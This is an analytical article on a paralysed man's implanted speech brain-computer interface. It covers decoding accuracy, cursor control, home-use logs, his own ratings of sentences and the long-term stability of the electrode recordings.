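Harrell can use the system with vocalized speech, in which he makes sound as he tries to talk, or silent speech, in which he moves his face without making sound. The team tested both in the Copy Task. The first two rows below come from the *Peer Review File*, and the others follow from them, assuming vocalized accuracy was 99.2%.

| | Vocalized | Silent |
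|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy | Above 99% | 96.5% |
| Words a minute | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Correct words a minute | About 30 | About 48 |
| Average time between errors | About 4 minutes | About 35 seconds |
| Time to say 20 words | 39 seconds | 24 seconds |

The 99.2% must come from vocalized speech, since silent speech reached only 96.5%. But the other headline figure, an average of 56 words a minute, comes from daily life. Harrell had largely switched to silent speech by then, and his speed in personal use had risen from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

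In the UC Davis Health announcement, Stavisky describes the system as "even more accurate (99%), keeping up as he attempts to speak faster". The decoder remains useful at higher speeds, but it makes more mistakes. The test closest to Harrell's everyday speech is the silent one, in which 3.5% of words were wrong. That error rate is higher than in 2024, but the speed was also more than one and a half times the 2024 speed.

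Silent speech is still a sensible choice for Harrell. It gives him over 50% more correct words per minute, and he finds it less tiring. In personal use, he can also correct the text on the screen before he sends it or plays it aloud.

The researchers speculate that the same difference in effort may explain the difference in accuracy. Making sound is hard work for Harrell, so he may try to move his lips, tongue and jaw more strongly and precisely when he does it. Stronger attempts should produce brain signals that stand out better from the noise, which would make them easier to decode.

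The researchers' own recordings only partly support the explanation that vocalized speech is easier to decode because its signals are stronger. In eight research sessions that included both kinds of speech, with 1,857 vocalized attempts and 1,008 silent ones, they measured how much the spike band power at each electrode changed when Harrell spoke. The array in the upper part of area 6v responded more to vocalized speech, the array in area 55b responded more to silent speech, and the other two gave mixed results. The explanation would lead one to expect stronger responses to vocalized speech in the arrays most useful for decoding, but area 55b is among the most useful and upper 6v is the least useful. But a larger response does not necessarily carry more information about which sound he is attempting, so this comparison does not rule the explanation out.

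Speed could also account for some of the difference. At 30.6 words a minute, each sound lasts about 60% longer than at 49.7, which gives the decoder more data to identify it. Card and colleagues had already suggested in their preprint that Harrell's slow speech was one reason for the good results in 2024. The decoder may matter too, because the text of the *Peer Review File* does not link the 96.5% to either the transformer or the recurrent network.

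Silent speech is not always much harder to decode. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, lists an error rate of 24.7% for silent attempts by the trial's earlier speech participant, compared with 23.8% in that study's main result. Harrell's team proposes recording the same prompts in several speaking styles on the same day. If Harrell also kept to one speed, the results could separate the effects of effort and pace.

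### What prompted sentences leave out

Most of the test sentences for the large vocabulary came from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations, so their wording is closer to everyday talk than newspaper text is. But the researchers removed sentences with grammatical errors or offensive language, and Harrell only had to read what remained, using the green square as his cue to start. He did not have to decide what to say, find a gap in a conversation or revise a sentence halfway through. The new paper acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the *Peer Review File*, that accuracy in independent conversation "was not consistently as high" as in the prompted tests.

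The system can print 125,000 different words, but the tests covered only a small part of that vocabulary. Even 250 ten-word sentences contain at most 2,500 different words, and in practice far fewer, because words like "the" and "you" repeat. Card and colleagues found that the decoder could identify words that had never appeared in its training data, but did better with words that appeared there more often. A score based mainly on common words will therefore tend to overstate accuracy on rare ones, which for Harrell could include the technical terms and proper names he needs for his work on climate policy.

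Fatigue is another gap in the testing. In the 2024 study, the team left out blocks in which Harrell reported being excessively tired. Only two of the 41 blocks were excluded, but their error rates were 8.3% and 5.3%, and the second came from session 15, whose official error rate is 2.5%. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the decoder can work, but in daily life Harrell may need to talk when he is tired. The new study did not measure fatigue systematically either, although the team compared his brain signals when he was awake with those when he was sleepy.

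### Steering a cursor from a speech area

Researchers first had to establish whether Harrell's implant could control a cursor at all. For decades, those building cursor BCIs had usually put the electrodes in the "hand knob", a part of the motor cortex associated with the arm and hand. Speech implants go lower down the same ridge. Singer-Clark and colleagues write that surgeons seemed to have to choose between good computer control and good speech, unless they implanted electrodes in both places, which may be impractical for some patients.

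Researchers already had reason to think the division was less strict, because earlier recordings had shown speech-related activity in the hand area and hand-related activity in the speech area. But nobody knew whether the hand signals in the speech area were good enough to steer a cursor and click.

In his first session, on day 39, Harrell tried six ways of controlling the cursor. He imagined moving a mouse or a paintbrush with either hand, and moving his tongue inside or outside his mouth. Several kinds of imagined movement worked in this and later sessions. He often relied on intuition even when the researchers told him to think about a particular body part ("I have to use The Force", he told them), so it is hard to tell which movement the decoder was using.

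Real head movements were a more serious complication. Harrell was used to a head mouse, and in early sessions he visibly moved his head along with the cursor. If the decoder depended on those movements, it would be of little use to someone who could not make them. In a later session he relaxed against his headrest and kept his head mostly still, and the cursor still worked. He continued to make small movements to see the screen, so the test makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the decoder relied on head movement.

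### How the grid test works

Singer-Clark and colleagues measured cursor control with a grid of gray squares. One square at random turned green, and Harrell had ten seconds to move the cursor to it and click. Clicking another square or running out of time counted as a failure. He did this in 17 three-minute blocks over four days between day 171 and day 468. The computer gave him no help during the blocks, and the decoders stayed fixed after he had calibrated them earlier in the session.

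He chose the correct square in 1,175 of 1,263 trials (93%) and the wrong one in the other 88, and he never ran out of time. Of the 111 clicks that landed outside the target, including those that hit no square, 107 were less than half a square's width away from it. This suggests that the main problem was imprecise steering. If the click decoder had often registered clicks he didn't intend, more clicks would have landed far from the target.

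A percentage alone says little about how useful a cursor is, because a user can score highly by moving slowly or by choosing among a few huge buttons. Researchers therefore convert the results into bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, a choice among four conveys two bits, and a choice among eight conveys three. The formula, which Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used for three earlier participants, is:

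*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*

Here *N* is the number of squares, *C* the number of correct selections, *W* the number of wrong ones, and *t* the time in seconds. If *W* is larger than *C*, the score is zero. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because, on a keyboard, the user would have to select the backspace key to undo the mistake. The formula subtracts 1 from *N* to allow for that key.

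If Harrell made 74 correct selections and 6 wrong ones in a three-minute block on a 14×14 grid, his net total would be 68. The grid has 196 squares, and log₂(195) is about 7.61, so his score would be 7.61 × 68 / 180, or about 2.87 bits per second. The same numbers of correct and wrong selections on a 6×6 grid would give about 1.94 bits per second.

He averaged 2.90 bits per second on the 14×14 grid, with a best block of 3.16, and 1.67 on the 6×6 grid. Singer-Clark and colleagues used the large squares in the first eight blocks and the small ones in the last nine, when they had also adjusted the setting that slows the cursor for fine movements, so the difference can't be attributed to square size alone. These averages equal about 20 net correct selections a minute on the large squares and 23 on the small ones. He became faster even though the targets were harder to hit, which suggests better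 settings, more practice or both.

The cursor settings listed for each session indicate that all nine later blocks took place on day 468. The 2.90 bits per second therefore comes from 27 minutes of testing on one day, soon after calibration, and is weak evidence of how well control lasts. It was also measured with the linear cursor decoder, which the team replaced on day 654. Still, Harrell's speech area gave him control within the range found in the earlier study by Pandarinath and colleagues, where people with electrodes in the hand area averaged between 1.4 and 4.2 bits per second.

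### The neural cursor against eye gaze

Harrell can also point with the eye tracker under his monitor, which needs no surgery. A referee asked how it compared with the neural cursor, so the team had him repeat the grid test with his eyes. The scores, from the *Peer Review File*, are in bits per second, with the standard deviation after each average.

| Grid | Width of each square | Neural cursor | Eye gaze |
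|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 2.0 cm | 2.90 ± 0.16 | 0.80 ± 0.33 |
| 6×6 | 4.5 cm | 1.67 ± 0.21 | 2.59 ± 0.26 |

On the small squares, the neural cursor conveyed more than three and a half times as much information as gaze did. Harrell reached 0.80 bits per second with his eyes, or about six net correct selections a minute. On the large squares, he made about 30 a minute with his eyes, and gaze was clearly faster than the neural cursor.

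An eye tracker can follow a glance across the screen almost at once, but its estimate of where the user is looking is slightly off, so it can select a neighboring target when the buttons are small. In the BCI's own menus, the team addresses this with large buttons and software that pulls the gaze point toward the nearest one. The software can't make this correction in an ordinary computer program because it doesn't have the positions of the buttons.

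The comparison on the large squares is probably somewhat unfair to the neural cursor, whose score comes from the early blocks. If Harrell had selected large squares as quickly as he later selected small ones, he would have scored about 1.95 bits per second. He might have done better, since large squares are easier to hit, but he would have needed about 30 net selections a minute to match his gaze score. The team collected the gaze results later. Testing both methods on the same day, with settings chosen equally carefully, would give a firmer answer.

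Harrell's habits fit the scores. He nearly always uses gaze for the large buttons of the BCI's menus and keeps the neural cursor for his personal computer, where many targets are small. His eye control stayed at its original level throughout the study, but ALS may eventually weaken it. He would then have to use the neural cursor for the menus too, and a video recorded on day 874 shows him doing so.

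## Records and ratings from everyday use at home

The records of Harrell's personal use cover far more time than the formal tests, but they include no known correct text to check the output against. The computers log when they are running and what they print, and Harrell rates most sentences himself.

### A day with the system

Harrell still needs his wife or another care partner to connect him and switch on the computers. The software then starts automatically. He and his care partners estimate that the daily setup takes about 20 minutes, according to the *Peer Review File*. In the essay by Harrell and Card, he says he then does about five minutes of calibration exercises. The eye tracker needs its own calibration each morning, which takes less than 30 seconds. He repeats it if he moves, if someone shifts the monitor or if the light changes.

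After that he can go up to 19 hours without further help. He usually sits in his wheelchair at his desk, with the BCI's monitor on an arm above the screens of his own computer. He presses each of the BCI's buttons by looking at it for half a second to a second. One button sounds a horn to get other people's attention. Since day 565, the neural cursor on his own computer has paused whenever he looks at the BCI's monitor, which keeps it from drifting and clicking on something by accident.

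He gained some of this independence late. The timeline in Card shows that until day 364 he needed a care partner's help to recalibrate the eye tracker, which he relied on for nearly all the BCI's menus. Since day 563, a care partner has been able to use an ordinary mouse if his gaze control fails.

The computer cart rolls between his bedroom and living room, and he has also used the system on his balcony. But the cart is too bulky to take out of the house, so he can't use his synthetic voice when he goes out. He told the team that he does not usually leave home. According to Peracha and colleagues, the team has built versions of the BCI's screens for his iPad and Mac, but both devices have to be on the same local network as the cart's computers.

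At a referee's request, the team listed the system's bulk as a limitation. They replied that the cart holds more computing power than a finished product would need, because the extra power lets them try out new software quickly. They added that researchers had already made a more portable BCI for reaching and grasping with the same type of electrode array. However, a grasping system doesn't need large language models, so a speech system is probably harder to shrink. Harrell ranks portability first among the improvements he wants, followed by a wireless connection, which would remove the need for the pedestals on his head.

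### What changed on day 281

On day 281, a change that the team calls a humanitarian exemption let Harrell's care partners run the setup without a researcher. Until then, a research assistant, Carrina Iacobacci, had overseen the setup and the sessions. On the days he used the system, Harrell averaged 3.7 hours before the change and 9.5 hours after it.

The earlier average probably reflects the researchers' schedules more than how much Harrell wanted to use the system. The increase may also overstate how much more he did with it, because a system that stays on all day logs the hours when he is doing something else, whereas a visiting researcher would have packed up after the session. On day 358, the team also added cursor control of his own computer, which gave him a new reason to keep the system on.

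Harrell could use the system without researchers in the room, but they were still heavily involved, despite a headline in The Next Web that read "no researchers needed". Card's timeline lists 25 changes to the system, from a new font to a new speech decoder, between day 295 and day 654, or about one every two weeks. Harrell also checked in with the team twice a week and texted them in between.

Harrell had been using the system independently for 131 days when the team fixed the calibration bug. Without engineers to find it, he might have gone on using a system that was learning poorly from his confirmed sentences. The records show that Harrell and his care partners could run the system from day to day, but they can't show how well it would have worked if the researchers had left it alone for a year.

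### Two years and 3,800 hours

The Next Web also described the result as "two years of independent daily use". The published data run from day 25 to day 678, and Harrell used the system on 444 of those 653 days. The table shows the periods before and after the change in permission separately. The day counts and the two averages come from the *Peer Review File*, and the other figures are calculated from them.

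| | Before day 281 | From day 281 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 256 | 397 | 653 |
| Days of use | 80 | 364 | 444 |
| Share of days | 31% | 92% | 68% |
| Average hours per day of use | 3.7 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Total hours | About 300 | About 3,500 | 3,801 |

Harrell used the system almost daily during the 13 months without a researcher in the room, missing only 33 days. The team considered his reasons private and did not record them, but suggests that he may have been traveling or may have chosen not to use the system.

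About 300 of the 3,801 hours were supervised, although a passage from the revised paper in the *Peer Review File* describes the whole total as "independent use". The same passage gives the period as 19 months, which matches neither the 653 days (about 21 months) nor the 397 days after the change.

By the time the paper came out, the headline had become more accurate. The video from day 874 dates from around the end of 2025, and Harrell was still using the system when he wrote the essay. If he continued without a long break, he had passed two years of independent use by June 2026 and, at his earlier pace, had used the system for about 7,000 hours. The published accuracy figures don't cover this extra year.

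Harrell spoke for only a small part of the 3,801 hours. UC Davis Health says he produced close to 2 million words, which would take about 600 hours, or 16% of the total, at the average speed of 56 words a minute. Peracha and colleagues, whose logs cover more than 4,000 hours, report that he used the neural cursor for 11.5% of the time. Even if he never did both at once, speaking and using the cursor would take up little more than a quarter of the hours.

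The rest includes time Harrell spent using the BCI's menus and correcting text, as well as periods when he wasn't using the system. The team's breakdown of the 3,801 hours has a category for this idle time, which could include reading an article or watching a video. Idle time still has some value to Harrell because he can speak whenever he wants, so the total is best understood as the time during which he could speak through the system.

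Some of his use may be missing from the records. Since day 462, six months after independent use began, he has been able to turn on a privacy mode in which the system saves no data. The logs don't show how much he said in this mode or how well the decoder worked. The mode matters more than it would for most medical devices because the recordings of his brain activity come with a transcript of what he was saying to his family, friends and colleagues.

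### How Harrell rated his sentences

After each sentence, Harrell can choose "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". He can also correct the text before he rates it. The team added "one word wrong" on day 303 at his suggestion. The published totals do not list that rating separately, so they presumably include those sentences under "mostly correct".

The table shows the results for all 183,060 sentences. The percentages come from the *Peer Review File*, except the last, which is the remainder. The count of corrected sentences is exact, and the other counts are estimated from the percentages.

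| Result | Share | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% | About 97,600 |
| Correct after Harrell fixed the text | 12.9% | 23,566 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | About 47,800 |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | About 14,100 |

A "sentence" in these records is everything Harrell says before he finishes an entry. He often puts several ordinary sentences in one entry, and the longest entry that the system decoded perfectly had 215 words. Long entries make the ratings look worse, because one wrong word means the whole entry doesn't count as correct.

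The first three rows add up to the 92% in the university's announcement. Nature Asia describes this as the share "rated at least mostly correct", but it includes sentences Harrell had to correct. NIH reports those separately, with 79% correct or mostly correct and another 13% corrected.

Harrell's corrections probably made little difference to the 92% figure. In the sentences he fixed, he changed an average of 1.33 words out of 10.5, so most of those sentences would have counted as mostly correct anyway. The corrections had a larger effect on the share of sentences that were exactly right, raising it from 53% to 66%.

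Harrell told the team that he rates a sentence "mostly correct" when at least two-thirds of its words are right, so an 11-word sentence could have three wrong words and still qualify. He added that most of the longer sentences he puts in this category have 85% to 95% of their words right.

The rule counts words, so it doesn't guarantee that a listener will understand the sentence. The team published a few examples with his permission. He rated "very decision because you will see so many jokes" as mostly correct, though his meaning is hard to guess. "We were to understand or figure out in that moment" is no harder to read, but he rated it incorrect. Another sentence he rated incorrect ended with a request for "access to the premium waters for the anna doll", which a listener would at least recognize as an error.

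The top rating, "correct," requires an exact match. Harrell has a practical reason to rate honestly, since generous ratings would make his decoder worse. He estimated that he accidentally hits the wrong rating button on less than 1% of sentences.

The researchers can't check the participant's ratings against the words he intended. He wants the technology to succeed, and he could overlook a small error in a long sentence. A peer reviewer asked whether the team had tried to measure how accurate his ratings were. The researchers described their instructions to him and their regular check-ins, but said they did not know how to measure accuracy objectively because they couldn't reasonably ask him about every imperfect sentence.

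The researchers could have asked him about a random sample of sentences, or checked every sentence from one session with him, as they did in the 2024 study. Doing this every few months would have shown whether his rating standards stayed the same as he got used to the system.

The ratings may also understate how well Harrell could communicate with the system. He thinks most of the completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If he tries a difficult name four times and succeeds on the fifth, the records show four failures and one success, even though he got his message across. The records can't show how often this happened.

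He also turns the rating feature off three or four times a week, sometimes because his chair is too far from the eye tracker and sometimes because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences, too few to change the averages. But it means the ratings cover almost no emergencies, when errors could matter most.

### What the ratings imply about word accuracy

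The tests measure words and the home ratings measure whole sentences, so the 99.2% and the 53.3% are not directly comparable. A simple calculation can put them on the same scale. Suppose that every word has the same probability *p* of being right, and that an error in one word doesn't affect the others. The probability that a sentence of *n* words is perfect is then

*P* = *p*ⁿ

Dividing close to 2 million words by 183,060 sentences gives an average of about 11 words. With *n* = 11, the results are:

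| Word accuracy | Where it comes from | Perfect 11-word sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | Prompted tests, vocalized speech | 92% |
| 96.5% | Prompted tests, silent speech | 68% |
| 94.4% | Worked backward from the home ratings | 53.3% |

The last row reverses the calculation by taking the eleventh root of 0.533, which is about 0.944. The ratings would then correspond to roughly one wrong word in 18, compared with one in 125 at 99.2% word accuracy.

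Much of the gap between 92% and 53% could come from silent speech, which Harrell came to prefer at home. If the system decoded his silent speech at home as accurately as it did in the silent tests, only about two-thirds of his sentences would be perfect. Fatigue, difficult words and the lack of a script could help explain the rest of the gap.

The 99.2% comes from the transformer, but most of the ratings describe the older decoder, and those before day 412 also include the effects of the calibration bug. The overall percentages therefore don't show how well the newest decoder did at home. An earlier version of the paper had a separate chart of the ratings after the bug fix, and one referee suggested also splitting the ratings at day 600, when the decoder changed. The team marked both dates on its day-by-day graph but removed the separate chart to make room for plots of sentence length.

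The calculation is only an illustration, because neither of its assumptions holds. Sentences vary in length, and short ones are much more likely to be perfect. If half of Harrell's sentences had two words and half had 20, the average would still be 11, but with 94.4% of words right, about 60% of the sentences would be perfect. Word accuracy would have to be about 92.5% for 53.3% of the sentences to be perfect.

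Errors also tend to cluster, as when the decoder miscounts the phonemes and loses the rest of the sentence. The 215-word entry is good evidence that accuracy varied a lot between sentences. If each word independently had a 94.4% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect entry of that length would be about 1 in 220,000, compared with about 18% if each word had a 99.2% chance. The decoder must have been working far better than average during those four minutes or so. When errors cluster in some sentences, more of the others are perfect, so the same 53.3% share of perfect sentences could occur with a lower word accuracy. The 94% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the period as a whole.

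This makes one of the stronger claims about the system hard to accept. Blackrock Neurotech, which made Harrell's electrode arrays, says on its web page *Casey Harrell* that the new study documented accuracy that "held above 99 percent" over nearly two years at home. If 99% of words had been right, the same calculation would give about 90% perfect sentences, but Harrell rated just over half as immediately correct. Nature Asia's summary, by contrast, lists consistently high accuracy in natural conversation among the things that still need work.

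The team reports that a higher proportion of sentences at home were correct in later months, a change too large to attribute to chance. When the researchers asked Harrell whether the new decoder was better, he said the answer was "a resounding yes". Over the same period, he began speaking faster and in longer sentences. Both changes should have made perfect sentences rarer, so the decoder may have improved more than the ratings show.

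### Correcting the text

At first, Harrell had to repeat the whole sentence if the system got any of it wrong. On day 227, the team gave him a correction screen, and the team has since redesigned it twice. Peracha and colleagues describe the three designs and report how long he spent on each attempt. The dates in the table come from Card's timeline.

| Introduced | What Harrell could do | Average time | Fully correct afterward |
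|---|---|---|---|
| Day 227 | Choose from the five most likely sentences | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Day 462 | Also replace single words, on a separate screen | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Day 616 | Replace sentences or words on one screen, with more ways to edit | 62 seconds | 59% |

To replace a word, Harrell looks at it and the system offers alternatives from ModernBERT, a language model that suggests a missing word from the words on either side. He can also add or delete a word, ask for new suggestions, or use his eyes to type on an on-screen keyboard. When he typed, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% for the other editing tools.

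Peracha and colleagues take the longer times as a sign that Harrell found the final design worth the effort. That is plausible, but other changes may also have contributed to the higher success rate. The new speech decoder, introduced on day 602, two weeks before the last redesign, may have left him with errors that were easier to fix. The team had also added several of the editing tools before that redesign. At some point Card told Harrell how important corrected sentences were for training the decoder, and Harrell says he has checked every sentence with a single mistake since then.

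If a sentence is "completely hot garbage", the participant marks it incorrect without trying to fix it. He guessed that when he tries, he gets a sentence fully correct about 30% to 40% of the time, which is at or below the rates in the logs. In conversation he may not bother to fix a small mistake, since people can often understand the sentence anyway, but an email or a report is more likely to need every word right.

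Of Harrell's successful corrections, 91.2% involved changing individual words. These took an average of 46 seconds, for sentences that averaged 18 words. Harrell tries to speak at 56 words a minute, not counting time spent on corrections, so a sentence of that length would take him about 19 seconds to say. Speaking and correcting it would take 65 seconds, or about 17 words a minute, which is still more than twice as fast as he could type with his head mouse.

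Correcting sentences probably took up much of his time, and may have taken about as long as speaking them. His corrections succeeded 23,566 times. If that was 40% to 59% of his attempts, he must have opened the correction screen for about 40,000 to 59,000 sentences. At the times given in the table, that would have taken about 310 to 690 hours, depending on how much he used each design. He spent about 600 hours speaking, by the earlier estimate.

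These figures are somewhat uncertain because the two accounts of the corrections don't fully agree. The corrected sentences average 10.5 words in the *Peer Review File*. Peracha and colleagues' study reports averages of 18 words for word-by-word corrections and nine for whole-sentence ones, which implies an overall average of about 17. The two analyses may cover different sets of sentences.

### Fatigue and sleep

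The decoder sometimes printed false sentences while Harrell dozed, so the researchers held a session to record his brain activity while he was asleep, sleepy, trying to fall asleep and fully awake. Spike band power, one of the two measures the decoder uses, differed significantly with his alertness.

To look for the same effect in daily life, the researchers used the eye tracker to tell when he was drowsy. If it had not found his gaze for at least two minutes, they classed him as tired or asleep. By this rule, 3,714 of the sentences in the analysis came from periods when he was tired or asleep, and 139,364 came from periods when he was alert. The sentences from tired or sleeping periods made up only 2.6% of the total, but there were at least five of them on 37% of days.

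The researchers acknowledge that the rule is rough. Harrell sometimes moves his chair out of the eye tracker's range, and he would then count as not alert even if he were wide awake. If he were very tired but still looking at the screen, he would count as alert.

It is also unclear how the false sentences affected his ratings. He couldn't rate sentences while he was asleep, so the percentages may leave them out. If all 3,714 were counted as incorrect, they would make up about a quarter of that category, and the system would have failed less often than the percentages suggest when he was trying to speak.

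The team then tested whether the decoder did worse when spike band power was low. Since they didn't know which words he intended, they compared the decoder's phonemes with those in the final sentence. If the language models had changed many of them, the decoder had probably done badly. On the day they chose as an example, sentences with lower power needed significantly more changes, and these sentences tended to come from times when he seemed tired or asleep.

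This supports the idea that drowsiness interferes with decoding, but it doesn't show how much accuracy Harrell loses when he is tired and still wants to talk. The tired group mixes real attempts at speech with sentences the decoder produced while he slept, and the sentences from sleep would need many changes because there were no words to decode. A better test would give him prompted sentences at several times of day and have him rate his tiredness before each set.

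Harrell says accuracy varies from day to day within "a relatively narrow and very high range", and that he doesn't save particular conversations for days when the decoder is working well.

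## Brain recordings over 22 months and the safety of the implant

Harrell's test scores and ratings suggest that the decoder stayed accurate, but they can't show whether the electrodes lasted, because a decoder that keeps learning can stay accurate despite a good deal of deterioration. The team therefore also compared the brain recordings from day 25 to day 678.

### Why implanted electrodes lose signal

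Electrodes in the brain can fail when inflammation and scar tissue separate the tips from nearby neurons, the array shifts slightly, the insulation breaks down, or wires snap. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a study of 980 electrodes from ten arrays that surgeons had removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days. The study found damage to coatings, insulation, shafts and tips. Harrell's arrays reached 956 days in early 2026.

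A signal can also change without getting weaker, and that alone can break a decoder with fixed weights. Suppose a cursor decoder uses two electrodes, A and B. A's neuron fires 10 times when Harrell tries to move right and twice when he tries to move left, and B's neuron does the opposite. The decoder subtracts B's count from A's, so the cursor moves right at a speed of 8 or left at the same speed. Then the array shifts, and A picks up a different neuron that fires in the same pattern as B's. Both counts are now 2 when he tries to move right and 10 when he tries to move left, so the difference is always zero and the cursor stays still.

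Both electrodes still carry strong information about direction, and a retrained decoder could recover it by subtracting the two counts from 12. But retraining would not help if the electrodes had stopped detecting neurons.

In the *Peer Review File*, the team suggests that earlier BCIs were especially vulnerable because they had simpler decoders, less training data and fewer electrodes. A change in ten electrodes would affect about 10% of a 96-electrode implant but only 4% of Harrell's 256.

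### Spikes and impedance

On each array, more than 90% of the electrodes (at least 58 of 64) detected at least two spikes (threshold crossings) a second while Harrell was speaking. The array in the upper part of area 6v sometimes had fewer active electrodes than the others.

The 2 Hz standard is low, but purely random noise, spread evenly over the frequencies the filter keeps, would cross the threshold only about once every eight seconds. Even so, a count of active electrodes does not show whether the spikes are related to speech.

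A referee also asked for the electrodes' impedance, their opposition to alternating current. The team had measured it in many but not all sessions, and it fell slowly over time. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that impedance in earlier participants rose sharply after surgery, then went through a similar long decline. They suspect the insulation was deteriorating, particularly at the edges of the arrays.

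In those participants, spikes shrank as impedance fell, but the background noise shrank at a similar rate. Harrell's system can tolerate this because it sets each electrode's threshold relative to the usual size of the signal. If that size fell from 10 to 8 microvolts, the threshold would move from −45 to −36 microvolts, and a spike that had shrunk from 60 to 48 microvolts would still cross it by the same proportion. Falling impedance is therefore a sign that the hardware is aging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that decoding is getting worse.

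### Comparing patterns across days

To find out whether speech still produced the same pattern of activity, the team measured how much spike band power changed at each electrode when Harrell went from resting to speaking. For each array, this gives a list of 64 numbers a day. The team then compared the lists using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two days' lists, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The result is 1 if the patterns match exactly, 0 if they have nothing in common, and −1 if they are opposites.

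The invented example below uses three electrodes and gives the change in power as a percentage.

| Day | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Electrode 3 | Similarity to first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 30 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Same pattern, half as strong | 15 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Partly changed | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Completely changed | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

For the third row, the top of the formula is 30 × 40 + 40 × 0 + 0 × 30, or 1,200. Each list has a length of 50, so the similarity is 1,200 / 2,500. The second row shows that the similarity would not change if the response to speech weakened by the same proportion everywhere, which is a limitation of the measure.

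The team published the results for four days spread evenly over the study.

| Array | Days 25 and 242 | Days 242 and 460 | Days 460 and 678 | Days 25 and 678 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 55b | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Area 4 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lower 6v | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Upper 6v | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

Over the full 653 days, three arrays had similarities between 0.66 and 0.78. A rescaled copy of one day's pattern could therefore reproduce about 44% to 61% of the other day's (the square of the similarity). The patterns were still recognizable but had changed considerably.

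These numbers are hard to interpret because power increases shared by both days raise the cosine similarity, even if the patterns across electrodes are otherwise unrelated. If speaking raised the power at every electrode by amounts spread evenly between zero and some maximum, two unrelated patterns would have an average similarity of about 0.75. The team could check for this by shuffling the electrodes on one of the days and recalculating, but the *Peer Review File* gives no such comparison. The similarities of around 0.9 between the last two days are somewhat reassuring, since unrelated patterns would rarely match so well unless the increases were nearly equal across the array.

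The first three columns each compare two days about 217 days apart, but the last pair is much more alike than the earlier ones. The recordings may have become more stable, but Harrell also switched from vocalized to silent speech during the study, and the two produce different amounts of activity on some arrays. If he spoke aloud on one day and silently on the other, the pattern could change even if every electrode still recorded the same neurons.

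The measure also compares speaking with resting, whereas the decoder has to distinguish one phoneme from another. An electrode's response to speech could stay just as strong while the sounds it responds to change.

The upper 6v array is the exception, with a similarity close to zero. It hardly responds to speech, so the differences it records between speaking and resting are mostly noise and don't form a consistent pattern. Harrell's cursor control depends mainly on this array, so the low similarity doesn't mean that it failed. A fair test of its stability would compare how it responds to intended cursor directions at different times.

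### Stable signals or constant retraining

The team argues that Harrell's decoder stayed accurate both because the brain signals changed little and because the decoder kept learning. The revised paper describes the brain's patterns as "quite stable for at least 19 months", but in their reply to a referee the researchers make the narrower claim that the signals are stable "on the order of weeks".

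Both descriptions can be true if the broad pattern lasts for months while the details the decoder needs change sooner. That would fit the earlier tests on stored recordings, in which a decoder worked for at least 20 days without new training data but needed to keep learning to last for months. It would also fit the jump in accuracy after background calibration was repaired on day 412. Harrell had been using the system for hours a day before the repair, so the signals were good enough to be useful even while the calibration was faulty.

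The study can't show how much each explanation contributed, because the decoder was trained on more data and later redesigned, and Harrell changed the way he spoke. Better decoding could have made up for worsening signals, or the signals could have been stable enough that much of the retraining was unnecessary.

The stored recordings could help answer the question. Researchers could train a decoder on the first few months and run it, unchanged, on prompted sentences from each later month. The increase in phoneme errors would show how much the signals had drifted. Running the same decoder with its learning switched on would show how much of the loss retraining could recover. Phoneme errors would be a better measure than word errors because the language models can hide a decline in the signal.

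### How BrainGate's earlier arrays lasted

Harrell's recordings look unusually good compared with those of people who had implants before him. In a July 2025 preprint, Hahn and colleagues analyzed 2,319 recording sessions from BrainGate's first 14 participants, who enrolled between 2004 and 2019. The participants had 20 arrays in total, each with 96 electrodes, and all but one were in the hand area of the motor cortex.

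On average, only 35.6% of the electrodes detected spikes at 2 Hz or higher. The average fell modestly, from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three, over periods of up to 7.6 years. More than half of the arrays still had at least 20% of their electrodes working over the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% of arrays in an earlier study of nonhuman primates.

Harrell's figure of more than 90% is not directly comparable with the 35.6% from Hahn and colleagues. Harrell's team counted spikes only while he was speaking, when neurons in a speech area are likely to be most active. Hahn and colleagues used recordings of at least five minutes from each session, whatever the participant was doing. Their participants also had older arrays, some with shorter electrodes. These differences probably account for part of the gap, and applying the same count to Harrell's full recordings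 would show how much. Even so, a future user shouldn't expect nine out of ten electrodes to work.

Although signals declined slowly on average, three arrays suddenly lost much of theirs within the first year. One did so after the participant's connector hit the headboard of her bed. For another, the wire connections inside the pedestal failed, and a repair with conductive glue worked for only about four and a half months. The researchers could not explain the third failure. A fourth array never worked well, probably because surgeons had unintentionally left its wires under tension and the electrodes stayed mostly on the surface of the brain. Harrell's recordings have been good so far, but he could still have an accident of this kind, and someone handles his two connectors every day.

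Spike counts don't fully predict how useful an array will be. Hahn and colleagues also measured how well each array's signals indicated which way a participant wanted to move a cursor. They split the decoder's output into a part pointing toward the target and an error, and divided the first by the second. Of the 14 arrays with suitable data, 11 kept a ratio above 1 throughout. The ratio rose slightly on average over the years. The best three arrays reached more than 4.5, compared with 6.29 for able-bodied people using a mouse, but a typical array reached only about a third of the mouse score. One participant had few electrodes with clear spikes but still had useful signals in spike band power, which Harrell's decoders also use.

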